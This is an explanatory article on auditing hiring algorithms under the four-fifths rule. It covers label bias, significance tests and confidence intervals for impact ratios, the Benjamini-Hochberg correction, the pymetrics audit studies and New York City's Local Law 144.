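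A developer who has measured error rates can estimate the ratio for a range of applicant pools. With a base rate of 0.50 in the reference group, the classifier above passes as long as the other group's base rate is at least 0.375. Knowing this condition is more useful to a buyer than knowing that the classifier passed once. The estimate still assumes that the error rates will be the same for real applicants, and they may not be. For example, if real applicants include more people who narrowly miss the requirements, the classifier will probably select more unqualified applicants by mistake.

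### What a difference in base rates means

This arithmetic takes the base rates as given, but a developer only has records of who was counted as qualified. The perfect classifier's ratio of 0.70 has two very different interpretations.

If the records are right, 35 of Group B's 100 applicants are qualified, and the classifier finds all of them. Flagging the classifier then means holding it responsible for a difference that existed before it made any decisions, and raising the ratio would mean selecting unqualified people or rejecting qualified ones.

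In the second case, each group has 50 qualified people, but supervisors unfairly gave poor ratings to 15 of those in group B. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcomes that affects one group more than another. The classifier reproduces the ratings perfectly, so it rejects 30 percent of the qualified people in group B. As with a model trained on a firm's own past discrimination, the impact ratio reveals a disparity that error rates measured against those ratings would miss.

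*Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) is closer to the first view. It argues that the ratio lacks the context needed to judge whether a test is objective and necessary for the job, which is the next question in the legal analysis. It proposes an alternative called the Objective Fairness Index. It also says that employers have thrown out assessments that failed the four-fifths rule without considering whether they were objective.

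Feldman and colleagues note that a drop in accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions. Their formula also applies to the recorded outcomes themselves, so a data set with base rates of 0.50 and 0.35 has disparate impact by their definition before anyone trains a classifier on it.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) distinguishes the quality a decision-maker cares about from the recorded measurement of it. It argues that someone who believes the groups are equal in the underlying quality should compare selection rates, while someone who trusts the records should compare error rates.

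An intermediate position is that the records exaggerate a real difference. Suppose an auditor concludes that half of the 15-point gap is measurement bias. The true base rates would then be 0.50 and 0.425, and a classifier that identified qualified people perfectly would have a ratio of 0.85. A ratio of 0.70 would be evidence that the classifier had enlarged a real difference. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* would leave the size of this adjustment to social research and public debate, which is reasonable, but an auditor with a deadline will have to make an assumption and state it.

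Under the 1978 rule, a low ratio only leads to a request for evidence, and an employer whose classifier accurately predicts job performance can supply it. A program that reports "fail" and stops gives the employer no chance to present that evidence. The objection that it is unfair to blame the classifier for a low ratio is therefore weaker in court than in software.

A better measure of the outcome is one kind of evidence that can help tell the two interpretations apart. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* gives the example of a university that defines success as graduating within six years. If students from some groups often graduate later than that, following everyone for a few more years would shrink the gap. An employer could similarly compare supervisors' ratings with sales figures or error counts, provided staff in each group had the same opportunities to do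 well.

Raghavan and Kim suggest looking for differential prediction, which occurs when the model that best predicts outcomes for one group differs sharply from the best model for another. Suppose that among employees who scored 70 on a hiring test, supervisors rate 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women as good performers. This gap may indicate label bias, but the test may also be a poorer measure of women's ability, or the women may have had worse assignments. Raghavan and Kim note that researchers usually measure differential prediction with linear models, and that methods for more complex models are still in development.

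A mathematical check can sometimes rule out label bias as the whole explanation for a difference between groups. *How to be fair?* (2024) calculates the range of true base rates for each group that could have produced the recorded data if biased labelling were the only distortion. If the ranges overlap, the groups' true rates could have been equal, but the overlap does not prove that they were. In one of its example data sets, the only possible rate for one sex was 5/7 (71 percent), while the range for the other was 27 to 41 percent, so it was improbable that the sexes had equal true rates and differed only because of label bias. In another, the ranges overlapped between 1/3 and 2/3. The ranges are uncertain when the data set is small.

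The most direct evidence would come from the people a classifier rejects. An employer could hire a small random sample of applicants from just below the cutoff and assess their work without telling the assessors their scores. If those from group B did consistently better than the records predicted, the records were probably biased against them. This costs money and is unsuitable for jobs where a bad hire could hurt someone, but it shows how applicants who would normally be rejected perform, which ordinary hiring data cannot show.

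None of these checks can detect past exclusion when the records are accurate. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court noted that the Black workers had long received inferior education in segregated schools. Duke Power's diploma requirement therefore reflected a real difference in schooling, and better records would have confirmed it. The relevant evidence was that employees without diplomas had been doing the job satisfactorily for years.

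## Simulations of the rule and of the tests used with it

In a simulation, researchers set the underlying selection rates, which are unknown in real hiring data, so they can count how often a flag is right or wrong. Roth and colleagues tested the four-fifths rule this way on two-stage hiring, where applicants must pass one stage, such as a written test, to reach the next, such as an interview. They also checked how many false flags disappear when a flagged disparity must be statistically significant.

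### Two-stage hiring

In their first study, Roth and colleagues drew minority and majority scores from identical distributions, so every flag was false. They used pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants and varied the minority share. In pools of 200 with 12 percent minority applicants, the rule gave false flags 10 to 35 percent of the time at selection rates of 10 and 30 percent. False flags were most common in pools of 200 to 400 with fewer than 50 hires.

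The two stages don't cause these flags. If the groups do equally well at both stages, each applicant has the same chance of being hired, and the number of minority hires follows the same hypergeometric distribution as in De Corte and Lievens' example of the medical course. Suppose an employer hires 20 people from a pool of 200 that includes 24 minority applicants. A proportionate share would be 2.4 minority hires. Two minority hires give a ratio of 0.81, which passes, and one gives 0.39, which fails. The chance of a flag, from one minority hire or none, is 27 percent.

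Roth and colleagues then added Fisher's exact test for the two smaller pools and a chi-square test for the largest, and found that this removed many of the false flags. The table shows the effect, calculated directly, for an employer who hires 10 percent of each pool.

| Applicants | Minority applicants | Hires | False flags against the minority, rule alone | With a significance test added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
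| 200 | 24 | 20 | 27% | 0% |
| 400 | 48 | 40 | 26% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 240 | 200 | 15% | 2% |

The first row contains a zero because the combined test could never flag this employer for rejecting minority applicants. Even if the employer rejected all 24 on purpose, the result would not be significant, because chance alone would produce it 6.7 percent of the time.

Roth and colleagues' second study used realistic score gaps taken from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Simulated employers who used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview, in which every applicant gets the same questions, failed the four-fifths rule about 75 percent of the time. The study also simulated a conscientiousness test followed by an interview. Across these realistic systems, significance tests reduced the number of flags only somewhat, as expected when the groups' underlying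 rates differ.

In the second study, a flag usually identifies a disparity in selection rates correctly but doesn't show what caused it. Roth and colleagues list the possible causes as chance, real score differences, an unfair process, or a combination.

### Three tests of the same counts

Suppose a screening program recommends 12 of 40 women and 30 of 60 men for interview. The selection rates are 30 and 50 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.60, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The EEOC's one-person check doesn't change this result, because men's selection rate would still be well above women's if one recommendation moved from a man to a woman.

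A significance test asks how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the underlying rates were equal. The answer is the p-value, and analysts conventionally call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The most common choice is the pooled z-test:

1. Combine the groups. The program recommended 42 of 100 people, a pooled rate of 0.42.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference between two groups that share this rate, √(0.42 × 0.58 × (1/40 + 1/60)) = 0.101.
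3. Divide the observed difference by the standard error. This gives z = 0.20 ÷ 0.101, or about 1.98.

Under a normal distribution, 4.7 percent of results fall at least this far from zero in either direction, so the p-value is 0.047, just below the limit.

Fisher's exact test replaces the normal approximation with a count of possibilities. It takes as given that 40 women and 60 men applied and that the program recommended 42 people. If sex made no difference, the chance that exactly k of the 42 were women is

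P(k) = C(40, k) × C(60, 42 − k) ÷ C(100, 42)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The chance of exactly 12 women is 2.3 percent, and the chance of 12 or fewer is 3.7 percent. A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one, which here means 22 or more women. They add 2.6 percent, for a p-value of 0.063.

The mid-p correction counts only half the probability of the observed result, 1.2 percent instead of 2.3 percent, so the p-value falls from 0.063 to 0.051. The next table adds two other variants of the z-test. Yates's correction shrinks the gap to account for people coming in whole numbers, and Upton's version multiplies the square of z by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of applicants.

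| Test | p-value | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled z-test | 0.047 | Yes |
| Upton's version | 0.048 | Yes |
| Fisher's test with mid-p | 0.051 | No |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.063 | No |
| Yates's correction | 0.075 | No |

An employer and a plaintiff could each find a respectable test that supports their side. But p-values of 0.047 and 0.051 are nearly the same evidence, and changing one of the program's decisions affects the p-value far more than changing the test does. If the program had recommended 13 women and 29 men, the z-test's p-value would have been 0.12.

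### Why Fisher's test misses more

*Exact inference for categorical data* (Agresti, 2001) shows why Fisher's test is so conservative. With two groups of four people and four selections in total, there are only five possible results, with one-sided p-values of 0.014, 0.243, 0.757, 0.986 and 1. Only the most extreme result is below 0.05, so an analyst using that cutoff has a 1.4 percent risk of a false positive when the groups are equal, rather than the intended 5 percent, and misses more real differences as a result.

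The mid-p correction usually brings the real risk of a false alarm closer to 5 percent, though the risk can slightly exceed that. Agresti considers it a sensible compromise but prefers an exact test where the error rate must not exceed its limit, and gives a lawsuit as a possible example. That is a fair argument for Fisher's test when a finding of discrimination depends on the result. The argument is much weaker for a developer looking for problems in a model before release, when a false alarm leads only to some extra checking.

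Alternatives to Fisher's test and Yates's correction mostly perform better in simulations of hiring data. In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared several tests and recommended against these two because they had substantially lower power than the z-test, meaning they were less likely to detect a real difference. The z-test performed reasonably well except in extremely small samples, and Upton's version controlled false positives slightly better under some conditions.

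Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact*, found that the mid-p version of Fisher's exact test outperformed the ordinary one across a wide range of typical conditions. It also controlled false positives better than the z-test in very small samples, although it sometimes had slightly less power. The two simulations are consistent enough to suggest using mid-p for very small groups and the z-test for larger ones.

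Morgan (2010), in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, reports that the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), the Labor Department office that monitored federal contractors' hiring, relied mainly on z-tests in its settlements. The office used Fisher's test instead for samples of fewer than 30 people with fewer than five in each group. Morgan expected it to keep using Fisher's test without the mid-p correction, regardless of what research on the correction showed.

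### Are the totals fixed?

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether Fisher's test should hold the total number of selections fixed. A fixed total suits an employer with 42 interview slots, but a program that recommends everyone who scores above 70 could select a different number from another pool. Critics therefore call it artificial to consider only pools that yield exactly 42 selections.

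Defenders of the test argue that it applies even to the program with a cutoff. If sex made no difference, the same 42 people would have scored above 70 whether they were men or women. An analyst can therefore shuffle the labels "man" and "woman" among the 100 applicants, and Fisher's formula calculates how often the split would be at least this uneven.

The main alternative, an unconditional test, treats only the number of applicants in each group as fixed. Since the common selection rate is unknown, the analyst calculates a p-value for every possible rate and keeps the largest. This makes the test conservative too, but usually less so than Fisher's. *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test* (2010) recommends work by Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, who found that unconditional tests keep the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level and generally have more power than Fisher's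 test.

Mitratech, a company that sells compliance software, argues in its guidance that the strict assumptions behind Fisher's test are rarely met in practice. Morgan notes that Upton's 1982 paper supported a model without fixed totals, but that Upton had changed sides by 1992. Some cases are mixed, such as when an employer knows how many people it will hire but not who will apply.

The way a classifier makes selections is a reasonable guide to which test to use. Fisher's model suits a program that ranks applicants and fills a set number of places, and the z-test or an unconditional test suits one that accepts everyone above a cutoff. Agresti suspects that much of the dispute arises because the methods behave differently with small counts. With several hundred people in each group and many selections, the tests nearly always agree.

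### Low power in small samples

Using a better test helps little when there are few applicants. Collins and Morris concluded that significance testing was of limited value in small samples because every test they tried had low power.

In the earlier example of 10 men and 10 women, with underlying selection rates of 30 and 20 percent, the four-fifths rule flags the disparity against women 59 percent of the time. The z-test detects it about 5 percent of the time, and Fisher's test about 2 percent. An analyst would need roughly 290 people per group for the z-test to detect this difference 80 percent of the time.

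Even the screening program's 100 applicants are too few for a z-test to detect a disparity of this size reliably. If the program's underlying rates were 30 and 50 percent, the test would be significant for a new pool of 40 women and 60 men only about half the time.

In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) warn against treating a nonsignificant result as evidence that the groups' rates are equal. An employer with 20 applicants will almost always get a nonsignificant result, however it chooses among them.

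One way to raise power is to accept more false positives. Morris and Lobsenz (2000) compared the z-test with a test based on the logarithm of the impact ratio and found that both had low power at the 5 percent level, according to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023). Morris and Lobsenz suggested a higher significance level, a one-sided test, or both. At a 10 percent level, the z-test's power in the screening example rises from about 51 to 64 percent.

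A one-sided test looks for a gap in only one direction, for example against women. For the screening program it roughly halves the p-values, to 0.024 for the z-test, 0.025 for mid-p and 0.037 for Fisher's test, so the three tests now agree. But the analyst has to choose the direction before seeing the data. Morgan objects that testing in one direction is inconsistent with Title VII, which protects men as well as women, and a federal appeals court recommended two-sided tests in *Palmer v. Shultz* (1987). *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* favours one-sided tests, because a plaintiff claims harm to a particular group. One-sided tests make sense for a plaintiff, and two-sided tests make sense for an auditor who checks every group and so has no direction to choose in advance.

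### Intervals for the ratio

A p-value doesn't show how large the disparity might be. Morris and Lobsenz's main proposal was to report the impact ratio with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the underlying ratio in 95 percent of samples.

The usual method calculates the interval on the log scale. For the screening program, the log of the ratio, 0.60, is −0.511, and its standard error is √(0.7/12 + 0.5/30) = 0.274. The limits are 1.96 standard errors either side, at −1.048 and 0.026, which convert back to ratios of 0.35 and 1.03.

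So the data are compatible with women being recommended at about a third of the men's rate, and also with no disparity. The interval includes 1.00 although the z-test was significant, because the two methods calculate the standard error differently, and with counts this close to the limit that small difference is enough to change the result.

An analyst can also calculate the interval directly on the ratio, without logarithms, which gives 0.28 to 0.92 and excludes 1.00. But the result then depends on which group's rate is the numerator. If the analyst divides the men's rate by the women's and inverts the resulting interval, it becomes 0.39 to 1.30. The logarithmic method gives the same interval either way.

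*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* recommends the direct method over the logarithmic method except in samples of about 50 or fewer, where the direct method behaves erratically. It does so partly because the direct method's lower limit is always the more cautious one. Housing cases usually compare rejection rates, and the plaintiff needs the lower limit to be above 1. For an impact ratio based on selection rates, the upper limit matters instead, and the direct method's upper limit is less cautious than the logarithmic method's. The logarithmic method is therefore the better choice for the four-fifths rule.

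Neither method works unchanged when a group has no selections. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to each group's number of selections and number of applicants before calculating the ratio. It barely affects the screening example, whose interval becomes 0.36 to 1.03, but it can give misleading results when a group has no selections. If an employer selects 0 of 20 women and 30 of 100 men, the adjusted interval runs from 0.005 to 1.26, which suggests that the rates could easily be equal. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value well below 0.01 for the same counts, so an exact test is safer when a group has no selections.

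### A Bayesian estimate

*Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* proposes replacing the usual pair of tests with a Bayesian estimate. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which impact ratios seem plausible before anyone looks at the data. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the underlying ratio is in any given range, such as below 0.80. Neither a p-value nor a confidence interval provides this probability.

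The priors are based on an imaginary court case. One is meant to be objective, and the others make weak or strong assumptions in favour of the plaintiff or the defendant. If the conclusion is the same under all of them, the choice of prior doesn't matter much. The paper tests the method in a simulation that varies the number of applicants, the share from the protected group and the proportion hired from each group. It concludes that the Bayesian ratio is more useful than the four-fifths rule or the z-test.

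A prior under which every selection rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely has the same effect as adding two imaginary applicants to each group, one selected and one rejected. A more sceptical prior adds more imaginary applicants, with the same selection rate for the added men and women. The table shows the results for the screening program under three such priors.

| Imaginary applicants added to each group | Probability that the underlying ratio is below 0.80 |
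|---|---|
| 2 (1 selected) | 85% |
| 20 (8 selected) | 74% |
| 100 (40 selected) | 34% |

The preponderance of the evidence standard in civil cases requires the plaintiff to show that a claim is more likely true than not. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* applies this standard to the posterior. The plaintiff meets it under the first two priors but not the third, so a defendant who could justify a strong prior would win with the same data on 100 applicants. Each side has to state its assumptions, so the disagreement is at least visible.

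The estimate also works for tiny groups. In Urbana's arborist selection, 5 of 17 men and 0 of 1 women were successful. With the first prior in the table, these results raise the probability that women's underlying rate is below four-fifths of men's from 40 percent to 43 percent. The increase is small because one rejected applicant provides almost no evidence, which the impact ratio of zero doesn't take into account.

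With a 50 percent threshold, however, the Bayesian test gives nearly the same results as the four-fifths rule, including the false flags, when the prior is weak and the number of applicants is moderate. This happens because the probability passes 50 percent at roughly the point where the observed ratio falls below 0.80. To avoid the false flags, an analyst needs a stronger prior or a higher threshold, such as 90 or 95 percent.

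Researchers have developed similar methods for classifiers. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020) includes a Bayesian test whose starting hypothesis is that the minority's selection rate is at least four-fifths of the majority's, instead of equal to it. *Size-Adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara et al., 2025) uses an ordinary significance test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for the small groups that result from combining attributes such as race, sex and age. As a group grows, the Bayesian intervals converge on the ordinary confidence intervals.

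### Trivial gaps in large samples

Significance tests have the opposite problem in large samples. The table shows the highest impact ratio that would be statistically significant in a z-test if the reference group's selection rate is 50 percent and both groups are the same size.

| Applicants per group | Highest significant ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 |

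A company that screens 100,000 men and 100,000 women can fail a significance test over a difference in selection rates of less than half a percentage point. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) uses the impact ratio instead of a significance test because its samples number in the thousands.

*Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact* (2012) argues that small differences should not count as adverse impact, even when they are statistically significant. It proposes measuring the size of a difference in standard deviations, or by the percentage of variance explained, which is the share of the variation in who gets selected that is associated with group membership. In the screening example, sex accounts for about 4 percent of that variation.

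The percentage of variance explained is a poor measure of harm when the harmful outcome is rare. Under that standard, the Boston police department's hair drug test would have been acceptable, even though the rate of positive results differed almost fivefold by race. Race explained less than half of one percent of the variation in who passed, because nearly everyone passed.

In 2020 OFCCP adopted a sliding scale for judging whether statistically significant disparities were also practically important. The agency was unlikely to find practical importance if the impact ratio was 0.80 or more, likely to if it was between 0.70 and 0.80, and very likely to if it was below 0.70. When selection rates were low, the agency could also consider the difference in percentage points, and it was unlikely to act on a gap of 2 points or less. The scale is less abrupt than a single threshold, but OFCCP probably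 would not have acted on the Boston test under it either, because the pass rates differed by only one point.

Many analysts now require both a ratio below 0.80 and a significant difference. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) does this and also corrects for testing many positions. The combination filters out most chance results in small samples and most trivial gaps in large ones, but it doesn't test whether the underlying ratio is below 0.80. The significance test only rules out equal rates, and analysts then compare the observed ratio with 0.80 as if it had no sampling error. With the z-test, the combination flags the screening program, even though chance would produce a ratio of 0.60 or lower about 15 percent of the time if the program's underlying ratio were exactly 0.80.

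### Three possible verdicts

Comparing the whole confidence interval with 0.80 avoids this problem and allows three verdicts:

- Flag the procedure if the whole interval is below 0.80.
- Do not flag it if the whole interval is at or above 0.80.
- Report too little data if the interval includes ratios on both sides.

Kruschke, a psychologist, proposed a similar rule for Bayesian estimates in 2018. It compares the range of most plausible values with a range of effects around zero that the analyst has decided are too small to matter. With the four-fifths rule, the analyst does not have to make that decision, because the 1978 text sets the threshold at 0.80.

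| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z-test p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 | 0.047 | Too little data |
| 48 of 160 | 120 of 240 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.78 | below 0.001 | Flag |
| 380 of 800 | 600 of 1,200 | 0.95 | 0.87 to 1.04 | 0.27 | No flag |
| 4,850 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.943 to 0.998 | 0.034 | No flag |

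The first two rows have the same ratio, but only the second has enough applicants to show that the underlying ratio is probably below the threshold. In the last row, the difference is statistically significant, but the interval excludes any ratio near 0.80.

The drawback is that small employers will rarely get a firm answer. With 40 women and 60 men, the verdict is "too little data" more than 80 percent of the time, whether the underlying rates are equal or are 30 and 50 percent. If both rates are 42 percent, an employer needs about 435 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of a clear "no flag". A 90 percent interval lowers that to about 340 but produces more wrong verdicts.

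Under the Uniform Guidelines, small numbers are a reason to gather more results, though an employer or developer might be tempted to treat a verdict of too little data as a pass. If the screening program kept recommending 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, its records would match the second row of the table after four similar rounds of hiring, and the verdict would change to a flag.

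## What data from deployed hiring systems show

Hiring software can pass the four-fifths rule overall and fail it at many individual jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4.2 million job applications that went through pymetrics, the company that made audit-AI. Every racial group had an impact ratio above 0.80 when all the applications were pooled, but more than one in six of the positions they could test individually failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants.

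### One vendor and 1,746 positions

The applications came from 3.4 million people and went to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend.

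| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions tested | Flagged | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |

A group is flagged at a position only if its impact ratio there is below 0.80 and the gap is significant at the 5 percent level in a z-test. The last column also corrects for the number of positions tested.

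The pooled ratios agree with an analysis that pymetrics had published. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misapplies the rule, because the Uniform Guidelines cover one employer's selections for a particular job. If a vendor's software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the pooled totals could look balanced.

The 82 positions still flagged for Black applicants after correction received nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, 26 percent of that group's total. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the highest group's rate, they would have recommended another 11,513 of those applications, an average gap of 29 percentage points. That gap is probably a little overstated because chance affects which group has the highest rate. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations at 47 positions.

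Differences by sex alone were rare. After correction, 17 positions had a flag for women and one had a flag for men. But when the study combined sex and race, 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with a flag for Black women. The figure for Black men was 35 percent.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Anyone who runs a significance test at the 5 percent level on 772 positions should expect dozens of false alarms, even from a vendor whose models treat every group alike. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which has three steps:

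1. Calculate a p-value for each position and rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each rank its own limit, which is 0.05 times the rank, divided by the number of positions.
3. Find the largest p-value that is within its limit. Treat that one and all the smaller ones as significant.

Here is how it would work for five positions:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant before correction? | Significant after correction? |
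|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No | No |

A p-value is more likely to remain significant if many of the others are also small. If 0.028 were the smallest of the five, its threshold would be 0.01 and it would not be significant.

The correction is designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among significant results to 5 percent, so perhaps four of the 82 flags for Black applicants are due to chance. This is approximate, partly because the correction covers all significant gaps, not just those with a ratio below 0.80.

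The correction removed 40 percent of the flags for Black applicants but 87 percent of those for Hispanic applicants. A rough calculation suggests that chance produced a larger share of the flags for Hispanic applicants. If four groups are equally large and have the same underlying rate, a given group will fall significantly below the highest one about 6 percent of the time. That would produce about 47 false alarms in 748 positions, and there were 46 flags for Hispanic applicants before correction. The close match is partly luck, because the real groups differed in size, but those 46 flags are weak evidence of any disparity against Hispanic applicants. For Black applicants, the same calculation predicts about 49 false alarms, and there were 136 flags.

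A position that is no longer flagged after correction may still have a real disparity, because positions with few applicants rarely produce p-values low enough to remain significant. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can investigate employers selectively. That is reasonable if the agency starts from a complaint about one position, but it would need the correction if it searched hundreds of positions for the worst ratios.

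### Which positions the study could test

Only 40 percent of applicants reported their race, and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 did so. Of the 1,746 positions, between 748 and 883 remained, depending on the racial group.

The minimum of 30 covers all racial groups together, so a position could qualify with very few Black applicants. Suppose 26 White and 4 Black applicants report their race, and the model recommends 15 of the White applicants. The study can flag the position for Black applicants only if the model recommends none of the four. If each of them has a 40 percent chance of a recommendation, compared with about 58 percent for White applicants, the model will recommend none of them only 13 percent of the time, so the study would usually miss the disparity.

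The flagged positions were much larger than the rest. Those flagged after correction had about 490 Black applications each, while the other positions in the test averaged at most about 170. Some of the smaller positions probably have disparities that the test could not detect.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data make them underestimate the total amount of adverse impact. They surely undercount the affected positions, because positions with too little data could not be counted. The percentage affected is less certain, because the untested positions could have more or fewer disparities than the tested ones.

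Some clients also sorted recommended applicants into finer tiers. A client that interviewed only the top tier would probably have had lower ratios than those in the study, since a stricter cutoff usually lowers the ratio. The applicants were spread around the world, with London the most common city, so the study applies an American rule to many people whom American employment law doesn't cover.

The data contain no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. The study can show where the models recommended one group less often, but not whether an employer could justify the gap or whether an equally good model would have produced a smaller gap.

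### Pooling and splitting

Pooling can hide a gap, as it did with pymetrics, but it can also create one. The table shows two pairs of invented jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 1.30 |
| Jobs 1 and 2 pooled | 110 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.95 |
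| Job 3 | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Job 4 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Jobs 3 and 4 pooled | 340 of 500 | 160 of 500 | 0.47 |

In the first pair, a gap against Black applicants nearly cancels out a gap against White applicants. In the second pair, Black and White applicants have equal selection rates within each job, but most Black applicants applied for the job with the lower rate.

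Splitting the data by position avoids both problems but leaves fewer people in each comparison. Suppose a vendor's models recommend 60 percent of White applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants at every position, a ratio of 0.70. At a position with 100 White and 25 Black applicants, a z-test detects the gap about 37 percent of the time. Pooling ten such positions raises the detection rate to more than 99 percent.

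A method that Mantel and Haenszel published in 1959 offers a partial solution. It compares the groups within each job and then combines the comparisons:

1. For each job, multiply the number of Black applicants recommended by the number of White applicants, and divide by the total number of applicants.
2. Do the same with the number of White applicants recommended and the number of Black applicants.
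3. Add up the results of each step across all jobs, and divide the first sum by the second.

For jobs 3 and 4, both sums are 80 and the combined ratio is 1.00, so the false gap disappears. For jobs 1 and 2, the sums are 52.5 and 55, and the ratio is still 0.95. An auditor therefore also needs the results for individual jobs, at least those with enough applicants.

Even when calculated separately for every job, impact ratios do not show whether one vendor's software repeatedly rejects the same people. Among applicants who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 percent received no recommendations, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 20 people, received no recommendations. Such repeated rejection can occur even when the impact ratio at every position is 1.00, because the same individuals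 can be rejected each time without belonging disproportionately to one group.

### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

An earlier audit found that pymetrics' models complied with the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit, in which researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's source code and data in the summer of 2020. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and used demographic data only to test models, not to train them. They also tried unsuccessfully to get a biased model through the tests by feeding the code doctored data.

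Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its staff were co-authors of the paper, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). According to the paper, the Northeastern team took the precautions of receiving the money in advance, as a grant that did not depend on the result, and keeping the right to publish whatever they found. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits of what they had examined.

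The main limit was that the models had been tested on past players, and the auditors did not check the results for real applicants. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal proportions from each demographic group. The model passed if its ratios were at least 0.8 when the cutoff was set at the 50th and at the 70th percentile of scores. The company said it also monitored models after release.

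Both studies can be right, because the applicants for a particular job may differ from a balanced sample of past players. That difference can change the ratio even if the model stays the same. A model could be released with a ratio of only 0.81 on the bias group, and a slightly different mix of applicants could then push the ratio below 0.80.

The way pymetrics chose its models may have contributed to the flags. It searched for combinations of game results that predicted well and had small gaps on the bias group, and a model chosen for its results on one set of people tends to do somewhat worse on another. This effect was probably small, because with about 2,000 people in each racial group, the standard error of a ratio at the 50th percentile is only about 0.03. Differences between the bias group and real applicants are a more likely explanation for most of the 82 flags.

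Pymetrics told the auditors that over 75 percent of players completed its demographic survey, but Bommasani and colleagues found race data for only 40 percent of applicants. One likely reason is that employers could decide whether pymetrics collected the data. Pymetrics supplied the data for the later study and could remove confidential company information, but it could not veto the findings.

### How New York City's law defines the ratio

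Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to publish impact ratios. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 can still comply.

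Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain how auditors calculate impact ratios. If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's selection rate, as under the 1978 rule. If a tool gives scores, the auditor does the same with scoring rates. A category's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the data.

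The median may be far from the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 20 men and only 5 women score above 90. The published ratio is 1.00, but the ratio is 0.25 for an employer that interviews only people who score above 90. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores instead. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because each misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. It shows that both could fail on data from a real recruitment tool as well as in theoretical examples.

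Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combined categories. The Uniform Guidelines do not require these combined comparisons.

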